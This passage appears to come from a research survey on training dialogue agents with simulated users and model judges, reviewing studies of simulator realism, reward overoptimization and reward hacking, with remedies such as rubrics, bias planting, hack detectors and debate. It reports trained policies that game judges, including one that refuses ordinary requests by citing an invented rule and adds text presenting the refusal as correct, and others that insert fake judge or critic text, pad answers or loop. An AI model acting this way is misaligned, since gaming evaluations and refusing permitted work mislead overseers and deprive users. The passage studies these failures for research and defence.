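The assistant trained with the simple role-player scored 88.5 with it and 72.9 with the human-trained user. This drop exaggerates the problem, because the human-trained user is harder in general. The untrained assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 60.9.

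It is fairer to compare assistants that face the same user. When the simple role-player was the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator scored 88.7. When the human-trained simulator was the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. Compared with the untrained assistant, training with the simple role-player raised the score by 20.0 points when that role-player was the user and by 12.0 when the human-trained simulator was. Training with the human-trained simulator raised the score by 20.2 and 21.6 points in the same two tests, and by 21.7 when the new simulator was the user.

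Testing these two assistants only with the simple role-player would therefore have shown no meaningful difference between them. Researchers often train with a role-playing model and then use the same kind of model as the test user.

### The partner as the environment's response rule

When an assistant is trained in conversation with reinforcement learning, its partner acts as the environment, because the partner's replies determine which situation the assistant faces next. Suh and colleagues argue that models playing the user answer too predictably. Real users rephrase their requests confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so the same line from the assistant can lead to many more situations.

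The difference in the variety of users' replies multiplies over a conversation. If a user has two plausible replies at each of four points, the conversation can take 16 routes. With ten plausible replies at each point, it can take 10,000. An assistant can score very well by learning what works on the 16 routes without ever training with a user who, for example, rejects a draft without explaining why.

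Longer conversations also give a real user more chances to write something unfamiliar to the assistant. If each of four replies had a 10 percent chance of being unfamiliar, 34 percent of conversations would include at least one. A poor answer to that message can then lead to another unfamiliar situation. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the human-trained simulator and the other trained using role-play with real openings. The gap between them widened as conversations got longer when the human-trained simulator played the user, but stayed roughly constant with the role-playing user, which is consistent with this explanation.

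The experiment doesn't isolate predictability, though, because the human-trained simulator was also a harder user, and harder practice might help even if it were repetitive. Training with a role-player whose replies are difficult but highly predictable would help separate the two explanations.

### What people preferred

The comparison with real users involved 283 people recruited online. Each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants side by side. After each turn, the participant picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

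| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against trained with simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Ties count as half a win. Training with the simple role-player brought no detectable benefit, although the interval is also consistent with a small one. Training with the human-trained simulator brought a clear but modest benefit, since people still preferred the untrained assistant in roughly four of ten comparisons.

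The partner probably doesn't fully explain why role-play training failed. Even with the human-trained simulator as the test user, the training judges had scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one. Participants saw no such improvement. They liked its thoroughness and polish, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points, and the judges may have rewarded those qualities too much. The test conversations also covered many subjects besides writing, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

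The human study also changed both the simulator and the source of the user's opening message. The simple role-player invented the opening, while the human-trained simulator began with a real one. Human ratings of the assistants trained with the other two role-playing simulators would have shown how much the openings mattered, but the study didn't collect them.

On WildBench, a benchmark made from difficult requests by WildChat users, three different model judges checked each response against a list of criteria. The untrained assistant met 51.1 percent of them. Training raised this to 53.6 percent with simple role-play, 56.6 percent with real openings, 57.7 percent with personas and 61.5 percent with the human-trained simulator. These results suggest that real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between simple role-play and the human-trained simulator.

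WildBench may favor the human-trained simulator, because both come from the same population of users. The advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, so its result may not apply to tasks with a correct answer.

Suh and colleagues also trained one assistant per simulator for the main comparison, so the intervals reflect variation among participants but not between training runs. They trained a smaller assistant too, with 1.5 billion parameters, but much larger models may gain less from realistic practice if they already cope well with confusing users.

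Another experiment had a better result with a role-playing simulator. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes CollabLLM, which trained Llama-3.1-8B with a prompted model playing the user. In a trial with 201 people, those who used the trained assistant worked more efficiently and rated their documents and the interaction more highly than those who used the original model.

Suh and colleagues borrowed their role-playing prompt, scoring instructions and much of their study design from CollabLLM, so the disagreement is informative. But CollabLLM started with a larger assistant, and its reward also covered the quality of the finished task and the length of the conversation, averaged over several possible continuations of each reply. A better reward may therefore make up for some of the simulated partner's unrealistic behaviour, although no one has tested this by changing the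 reward and the partner separately.

### Would a frontier model be a better partner?

One possible fix for an unrealistic simulator is a stronger model. Suh and colleagues tried this with the persona version, replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-14B and then with Qwen3-32B. Assistants trained with these three simulators met 57.7, 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the WildBench criteria, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

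Larger human-trained simulators did produce better assistants, which met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the criteria with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest human-trained simulator produced an assistant at least as good as the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player.

These results suggest that general ability is a weak reason to choose a conversation partner when the assistant will work with people. A stronger model can write more fluent requests without behaving more like a person who types half a sentence and changes the subject. But the study didn't include a frontier model as a simulator, and a much stronger model might be more convincing when instructed to act like a confused or impatient person.

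Social role-play also differs from ordinary chat because the partner has a goal of its own, as in SOTOPIA. An agent may learn to bargain better from a partner that bargains well. If the finished agent will mostly deal with other AI systems, a frontier model may even be the realistic choice of partner. Testing this would require training copies of one agent, each with a different partner (a small model, a frontier model or a human-trained model), and then having people play the other character.

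Researchers can also leave out the simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant to write single replies to stored conversations between real people and older assistants. This copy met 61.0 percent of the WildBench criteria, more than any assistant trained with a role-player and about the same as the one trained with the human-trained simulator. The method has an advantage on WildBench because the benchmark also tests single replies to stored conversations.

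In live tests, the assistant trained on single replies did worse than the one trained with the human-trained simulator, whichever simulator played the test user. Compared with the assistant trained with the persona role-player, it was 4.1 points ahead when the new human-trained simulator played the user, but 1.0 point behind when the user was the role-player that began with real openings. Training with a live partner therefore isn't automatically better than training on real stored conversations. SOTOPIA-RL and LHRL-VGR also train on stored conversations, but models wrote both sides, so they lack the advantage of real conversations.

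### Real and simulated customers

Customer service allows a cleaner comparison of real and simulated users. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders, and a program, rather than a model judge, determines whether the agent succeeded by checking that the database ends in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, and the highest success rate was 77.8 percent.

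Differences between how GPT-4o and people wrote as customers may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent contained polite language, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once, while a person might ask only for help with a return, leaving the agent to find out which order and item.

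To measure realism, Zhou and colleagues combined these differences with success rates and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. More capable models were more realistic within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that a bigger role-player didn't train a better assistant.

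The results for fine-tuned simulators are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models trained specifically for user simulation or humanlike behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for realism. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, though it was trained on data from WildChat users with the method that Suh and colleagues later adapted.

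The agent also succeeded less often with each of the four simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on open-ended chat may not suit τ-bench. Training a simulator on real users' conversations seems to help when the agent practices on similar conversations, so a service agent probably needs a simulator trained on real service conversations.

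Better instructions aren't a dependable fix either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human-like, but the realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In the chat experiment, personas produced a slightly better assistant than real openings alone, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The automatic check also has weaknesses. Participants rated as successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed it, and they rated a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent therefore concerns the final state of the database, not participants' satisfaction.

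Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations in place of the participants. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded, but its overall rating was higher by 18 percent of the scale. A model that both plays the customer and rates the service could therefore make an agent look better, because it may be easier to serve than a person and may also give the same conversation a higher overall rating.

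*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study using the shop tasks, found a smaller average difference between people and simulators. The study kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 45.2 percent with people in the United States as customers.

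The human figure looks much worse than it is because people did only 18 of the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, where simulated customers had succeeded in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of attempts. The simulated average for these tasks was therefore 50 percent, and the overall gap between the simulated and human figures was about 5 points.

Individual levels differed more. People succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts at the hardest tasks, where the simulated customer had failed all five times, but in only 39.0 percent at the 60 percent level. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how they were selected, because five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 31 percent would all fail about 16 percent of the time.

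The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English at almost every level of difficulty. An agent trained only with the simulated customer could therefore improve its score without getting better at serving these speakers.

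Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than conversations with simulators. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed the failure to the user alone in 62.2 percent of those with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulators. A service agent should learn to handle some of these human mistakes. Others may come from the experiment, because the participants in both studies were acting out written instructions and had no order of their own to return.

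*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes training two Qwen3 models on airline and shop tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulating the customer. The simulator's instructions describe vagueness and changes of mind as rare, so the models get little practice handling either.

Agents trained with simulated users can still perform well with other users. *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents in eight interactive environments, reports that the agents performed well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents with learned simulators and tests them with a range of frontier models as users, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Testing with several models can reveal that an agent has adapted to one model's habits, but it can miss adaptation to habits that all the models share.

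Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. They also recommend testing a simulator on human conversations that were not used to improve it.

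## Controlled experiments on training against a judge

Human ratings and changes of partner can show that a goal score is too high, but they rarely show whether training against the judge caused the error. In SOTOPIA-π, the gap between GPT-4's scores and human ratings grew during training, but the agent had also imitated GPT-4, which may have contributed to the gap. Controlled experiments make the cause easier to isolate. Researchers train a model against one judge and check whether that judge's scores diverge from a better measure of quality that was not used in training. Most of these experiments use single-turn tasks, in which the model answers one prompt and gets no reply, so they provide evidence about judges but very little about conversation partners.

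### A rising proxy and a falling gold score

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022, with a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and picked the better of two answers to a written instruction. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons and used most of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one proxy, while the gold model scored the policy's answers without influencing the training.

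The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). $\alpha$ reflects the early gain in quality, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and returns to its starting level when $d$ is about 12. If $\beta$ is 0.3 instead, the score peaks at 3.1 when $d$ is about 10. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so a policy could train against them for longer before its real quality fell.

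Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random mistakes by the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, some of the training would go into fitting the noise, in the proportion given by the earlier formula for noisy goal scores. But under simple assumptions, true quality would still rise whenever the proxy's score did.

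A penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which GRPO normally includes, worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the policy's gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. According to Aouad and colleagues, later work found the same rise and fall when training directly on preferences without a reward model, which is how SDPO trains its dialogue agent.

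Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and they cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with modern judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which rated answers to everyday instructions from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

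Three small open models then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They hacked every judge that scored without reasoning. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but didn't prevent the hacking. A drift penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

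With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This was a success by the standard of the earlier experiment, because both the proxy and gold scores rose.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing an invented rule against them, and to add text presenting the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and further changes aimed at this trick didn't stop it from working.

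The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also relied on manipulative text. It scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The two policies built on Qwen models didn't do as well.

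A high score from a second, stronger judge therefore does not prove that the answers are good. Adding this judge exposes only exploits that fool the training judge but not the second one. If both judges share a weakness, both scores rise and the answers appear to have improved. In this case, reading a few answers would have revealed more than adding the second judge did.

The shared weakness may partly come from how the small judges were trained. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the policies again hacked only the small judge. A judge trained to copy another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. This can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have accepted the same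 answers.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which judges would remain reliable when a model was trained against them. The table gives that agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell through reward hacking |
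| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Fell through reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Stayed low through reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deceptive answers |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet policies trained against it earned far higher gold scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable judges, mentions a similar case in which a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. The high correlations with human judgments that dialogue papers cite for their judges are also static measurements,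 so they are weak evidence about what happens once an agent trains against the judge.

For dialogue, the most direct warning is that using separate judges for training and testing gives only partial protection. LHRL-VGR trains with Claude as the judge and tests with GPT-4o, which protects the result against flaws found only in Claude but not against flaws the two models share. A live partner might add some protection, because a line written for the judge would probably puzzle the other speaker, and the judge would see the puzzled reply. LHRL-VGR and SOTOPIA-RL don't have this protection because they score candidate lines before anyone answers them.

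### Judges that work from a rubric

A common response to unreliable scores is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria to check one at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which took no part in the training, rechecked whether the answers met the criteria.

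Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, so by the end most of the policy's apparent gains were judging errors. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. That is much lower, but it means the panel unanimously rejected roughly one in six of the medical criteria newly credited by the model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge.

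The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three have counterparts in dialogue. For example, a judge makes the second kind of error if it accepts Ada's announcement that the blanket is hers when Luis has agreed to nothing.

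Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After training with the stronger medical judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but on a seven-point scale they scored 2.91 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, while less than 9 percent went to accuracy checks and things to avoid.

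A goal score is nearly a rubric with one criterion. If Ada nags Luis until he gives up the blanket, a judge can correctly give her a 10 for a conversation that most people would consider worse. SOTOPIA's relationship rating may reveal this if the paper reports it separately.

The panel's accuracy is also uncertain, though it agreed with human graders about as well as they agree with each other. But a fixed bias in the panel can't explain a gap that grows during training. Such a bias also cancels out of $\Delta$ in the comparison with human ratings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on the same reasoning, rescoring answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family.

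Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide, without a second judge, when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As long as the two probabilities converge, the policy is still learning what the rubric requires. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. With the weak judges, it peaked in mid-training while the training reward kept rising.

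### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in an environment called CHERRL. The reward was a judge's ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. The researchers could then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

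They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions with each of the four biases, and hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. On health questions, the policy began to exploit the blessing bonus at about step 68 and the word bonus at about step 91, but the self-praise bonus only at about step 460.

The delay depended on how often the feature already occurred in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it. Blessings and the chosen words were about equally common in both. In dialogue, many of the likely biases involve features that often accompany real success, such as warmth, compromise and explicit agreement. An agent could start to exaggerate these early, and the change would look like progress.

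Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. In the instruction-following runs, self-praise lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. The damage again did not show up on a public benchmark with a model judge, as the score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, was 10.5, slightly above the original 10.3.

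CHERRL's "clean" score comes from a model judge too, and a planted bonus is probably simpler than a natural bias. The environment is still useful for testing detectors, because the researchers know roughly when the hacking began. They built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones and looks for suspicious trends, without access to the separate scores. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison covered only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

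### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Most judges accept some bad answers, but a policy can exploit a flaw only if it happens to produce the right kind of bad answer during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this into a prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They define a flaw's *exposure* as the number of rewarded bad answers it can be expected to produce per training step:

$$E = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

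$N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw, and $a$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. One flaw appears in 2 percent of them and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, which gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another flaw appears in 0.5 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, which gives about 1.2. By this count, the first flaw is the greater concern, because the policy is rewarded for it more than twice as often. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous because the judge accepts it at a higher rate.

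One actual run came close to these numbers. Answers that claimed special authority made up 2.1 percent of the policy's output, and the judge accepted 61 percent of them. Answers that asserted a proof without giving one made up 0.6 percent, and the judge accepted 90 percent of them. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics problems with integer answers, and seven judges that compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone bracket and a bare statement that the answer is correct. The original policy almost never produced them, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and planted empty ones. Each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then used hidden answer keys to identify which rewarded answers were wrong.

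The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the correct flaw in 6 runs, and the policy's own tendency to produce the flaw did so in 2. In 6 further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different flaws, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all 6.

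General accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it was built from, but on hard problems the policy exploited that judge in all three runs and the original model in only one of three.

Fixing the predicted flaw doesn't make the judge safe. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had dominated an earlier run, the policy found another one, and the first exploitation came only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, once that exploit filled most of a group, a flaw that the judge accepted even more often replaced it.

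In dialogue, the formula suggests paying close attention to the imitation stage. Lyu and colleagues planted flaws by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them. Dialogue researchers may do the same by accident when they fine-tune an agent on conversations that a model judge has scored highly, as in SOTOPIA-π. An agent that learns to make vague agreements this way would start reinforcement learning with a habit that the judge already rewards. Researchers could estimate this risk beforehand by having people label false agreements in a few hundred conversations from the starting agent and checking how often the judge credits them. The partner would affect the result, since a false agreement is easier to produce with someone who rarely objects.

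### Why hard tasks are riskier

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. No exploitation appeared on easy problems, even for some flaws with high exposure. GRPO's comparison within a group may explain this difference.

Suppose the judge gives each of eight answers a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of them. The average reward is $q$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}q(1-q)}$, in the version that divides by seven instead of eight, so the advantage of an accepted answer is

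$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one answer in the group, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. A bad answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem can therefore push the policy seven times as strongly as one it accepts on an easy problem. In the actual runs, the ratio was about 2.6, because the judges accepted around a fifth of the answers to hard problems and under two thirds of those to easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

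The same arithmetic applies when a judge gives goal scores and the scores in a group take only two values. If Ada attempts the blanket scene eight times and gets a 9 for one false agreement and a 3 for each of seven honest attempts, the false agreement has an advantage of about 2.5. If four of the honest attempts had also earned a 9, its advantage would be about 0.72. Training only on scenarios that the agent usually fails, which is a natural way to try to improve on SOTOPIA-hard, may therefore give the judge's mistakes more influence. Honest successes in each group reduce that influence, which is one good reason to start with an agent that can already achieve some of its goals.

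### Debate as a remedy

The remedies tested so far in this line of work, such as larger judges, drift penalties and written criteria, mostly delay or reduce reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google DeepMind, tried a different approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model reads both and decides. If six of the judge's eight votes favor the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

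The reward comes only from the judge's verdict, apart from penalties for format and length. The researchers measure real accuracy against hidden correct answers, which makes this a stronger test than one that relies on a gold judge.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions included text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Most dialogue tasks have no hidden answer key to show when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is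 more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

The critic also needed a length limit. In early experiments without one, it learned to overwhelm the judge with long objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still quibbled and sometimes blustered. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge in a blog summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a length limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

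Simpler changes didn't work. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions, and requiring numbered steps lowered accuracy. Adding critics that didn't learn alongside the generator was no better than using the judge alone. Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies made one round of criticism less protective, but letting the generator answer the critic restored much of the lost protection.

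The results come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the correct answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Kenton and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which training with a critic raised accuracy but made judge hacking worse. They note that the other team used easier problems, most of which its model could solve from the start, and they think this is why the team artificially weakened the model.

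In SOTOPIA, Ada's conversation partner, Luis, wants the blanket for himself and doesn't know her private goal, so he has no reason to tell the judge that she failed to achieve it. A debate version would add a separate critic after the conversation, with access to Ada's goal and the full transcript. The critic could catch a false agreement by pointing out that Luis never said yes, which a judge can check more easily than a step in a proof. But no fact in the transcript settles whether half a night with the blanket deserves a 5 or a 7, and a persuasive critic might just teach the judge to mark every compromise down.

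Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such subjective tasks by replacing the correct answers with a stronger model that is kept out of training. The deceptive policies that Liu and colleagues trained would have passed such a test. For dialogue, it would be safer to have people rate a sample of conversations from early and late in training, once with the critic and once without.

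## Exploits seen in dialogue training and the fixes tried

Researchers who train on conversations tend to mention exploits and their fixes briefly, in an appendix or a footnote. Their reports are less systematic than the controlled experiments, but they cover a problem that can't be seen in single answers. An agent can learn which lines make its partner give in, as well as how to write lines that the judge overrates.

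### What a small judge rewarded

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line in human-written everyday conversations. The judge, also Qwen2.5-3B, compared each attempt with the real line and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. The model had no live partner to influence and no goal to reach, so any exploit had to work on the judge.

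The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could reason before answering, but people did not find the replies better. Two annotators, who did not know which replies were real, compared 100 replies from each model with the human ones. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5 percent, and neither judge-trained model won any comparisons. Fine-tuning directly on the human lines gave a win rate of 47.25 percent. A version that also rewarded reasoning that made the human line more probable reached 49.75 percent, almost level with real people.

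The judge-trained model wrote far too much, reaffirmed details both speakers already knew, asked needless clarifying questions and repeated recent lines word for word. It also put alternative replies in parentheses, which presumably gave it several chances to match the real line. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other hacks then appeared.

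All of these hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which Gandhi and colleagues left out of training because of its cost and rate limits, though they give no figures for the difference. A stronger judge can therefore catch faults that a 3-billion-parameter judge misses, and using one to re-score a sample every few hundred steps would be an inexpensive way to detect hacking. But the agent had searched for weaknesses in Qwen, and an agent trained against Claude would keep whatever worked on Claude. The deceptive refusals in the experiments by Liu and colleagues fooled judges much larger than the one used in training, which is a good reason not to assume that few hacks would work on Claude.

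On 50 samples, Claude's ratings of intention and style, two qualities that matter in conversation, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings, so the researchers dropped both from the reward. The two qualities they kept had correlations above 0.5.

The scoring instructions are probably partly to blame. A long reply covers more of the real line's content than a short one, so even a perfect reader might give a rambling reply full marks for completeness. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* includes a comparison model trained on a similar reward, but the judge was instructed to penalize unsupported content and was far larger, at 397 billion parameters. People mistook that model's replies for the real user's about half the time. The model was also larger and had first been trained to imitate real replies, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

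### Penalties for repetition and length

The LHRL-VGR agent had a repetition problem too. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for each reply by

$$r_{\text{rep}} = 1 - F(a_i, a_{i-2})$$

where $F$ measures, from 0 to 1, how many word pairs the agent's new line $a_i$ shares with its previous line $a_{i-2}$. Without this factor, two characters planning an activity for their team spent the last six turns exchanging the same two messages of thanks.

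Removing the penalty barely changed the goal score, which fell from 7.63 to 7.59, while the average of the seven SOTOPIA ratings fell from 3.69 to 3.53. The small change in goal score makes sense, because endless thanks don't undo a plan the characters have already made. A researcher who watches only the goal score could therefore miss the loop.

The penalty can lower the reward for useful repetition. Suppose Luis ignores Ada's offer of the jumper and she makes it again. If the second offer earns a goal reward of 0.75 but has an overlap of 0.4 with her last line, its final reward is 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 earned by a new line that achieves nothing.

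The repetition penalty can also fail to stop useless repetition. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the reward for following the strategy. A character named Rafael, who was trying to confirm a family connection, then kept promising to send an email "later today". If all eight replies in a group contain the same promise, the penalty lowers their rewards by about the same amount, so the agent learns little from it.

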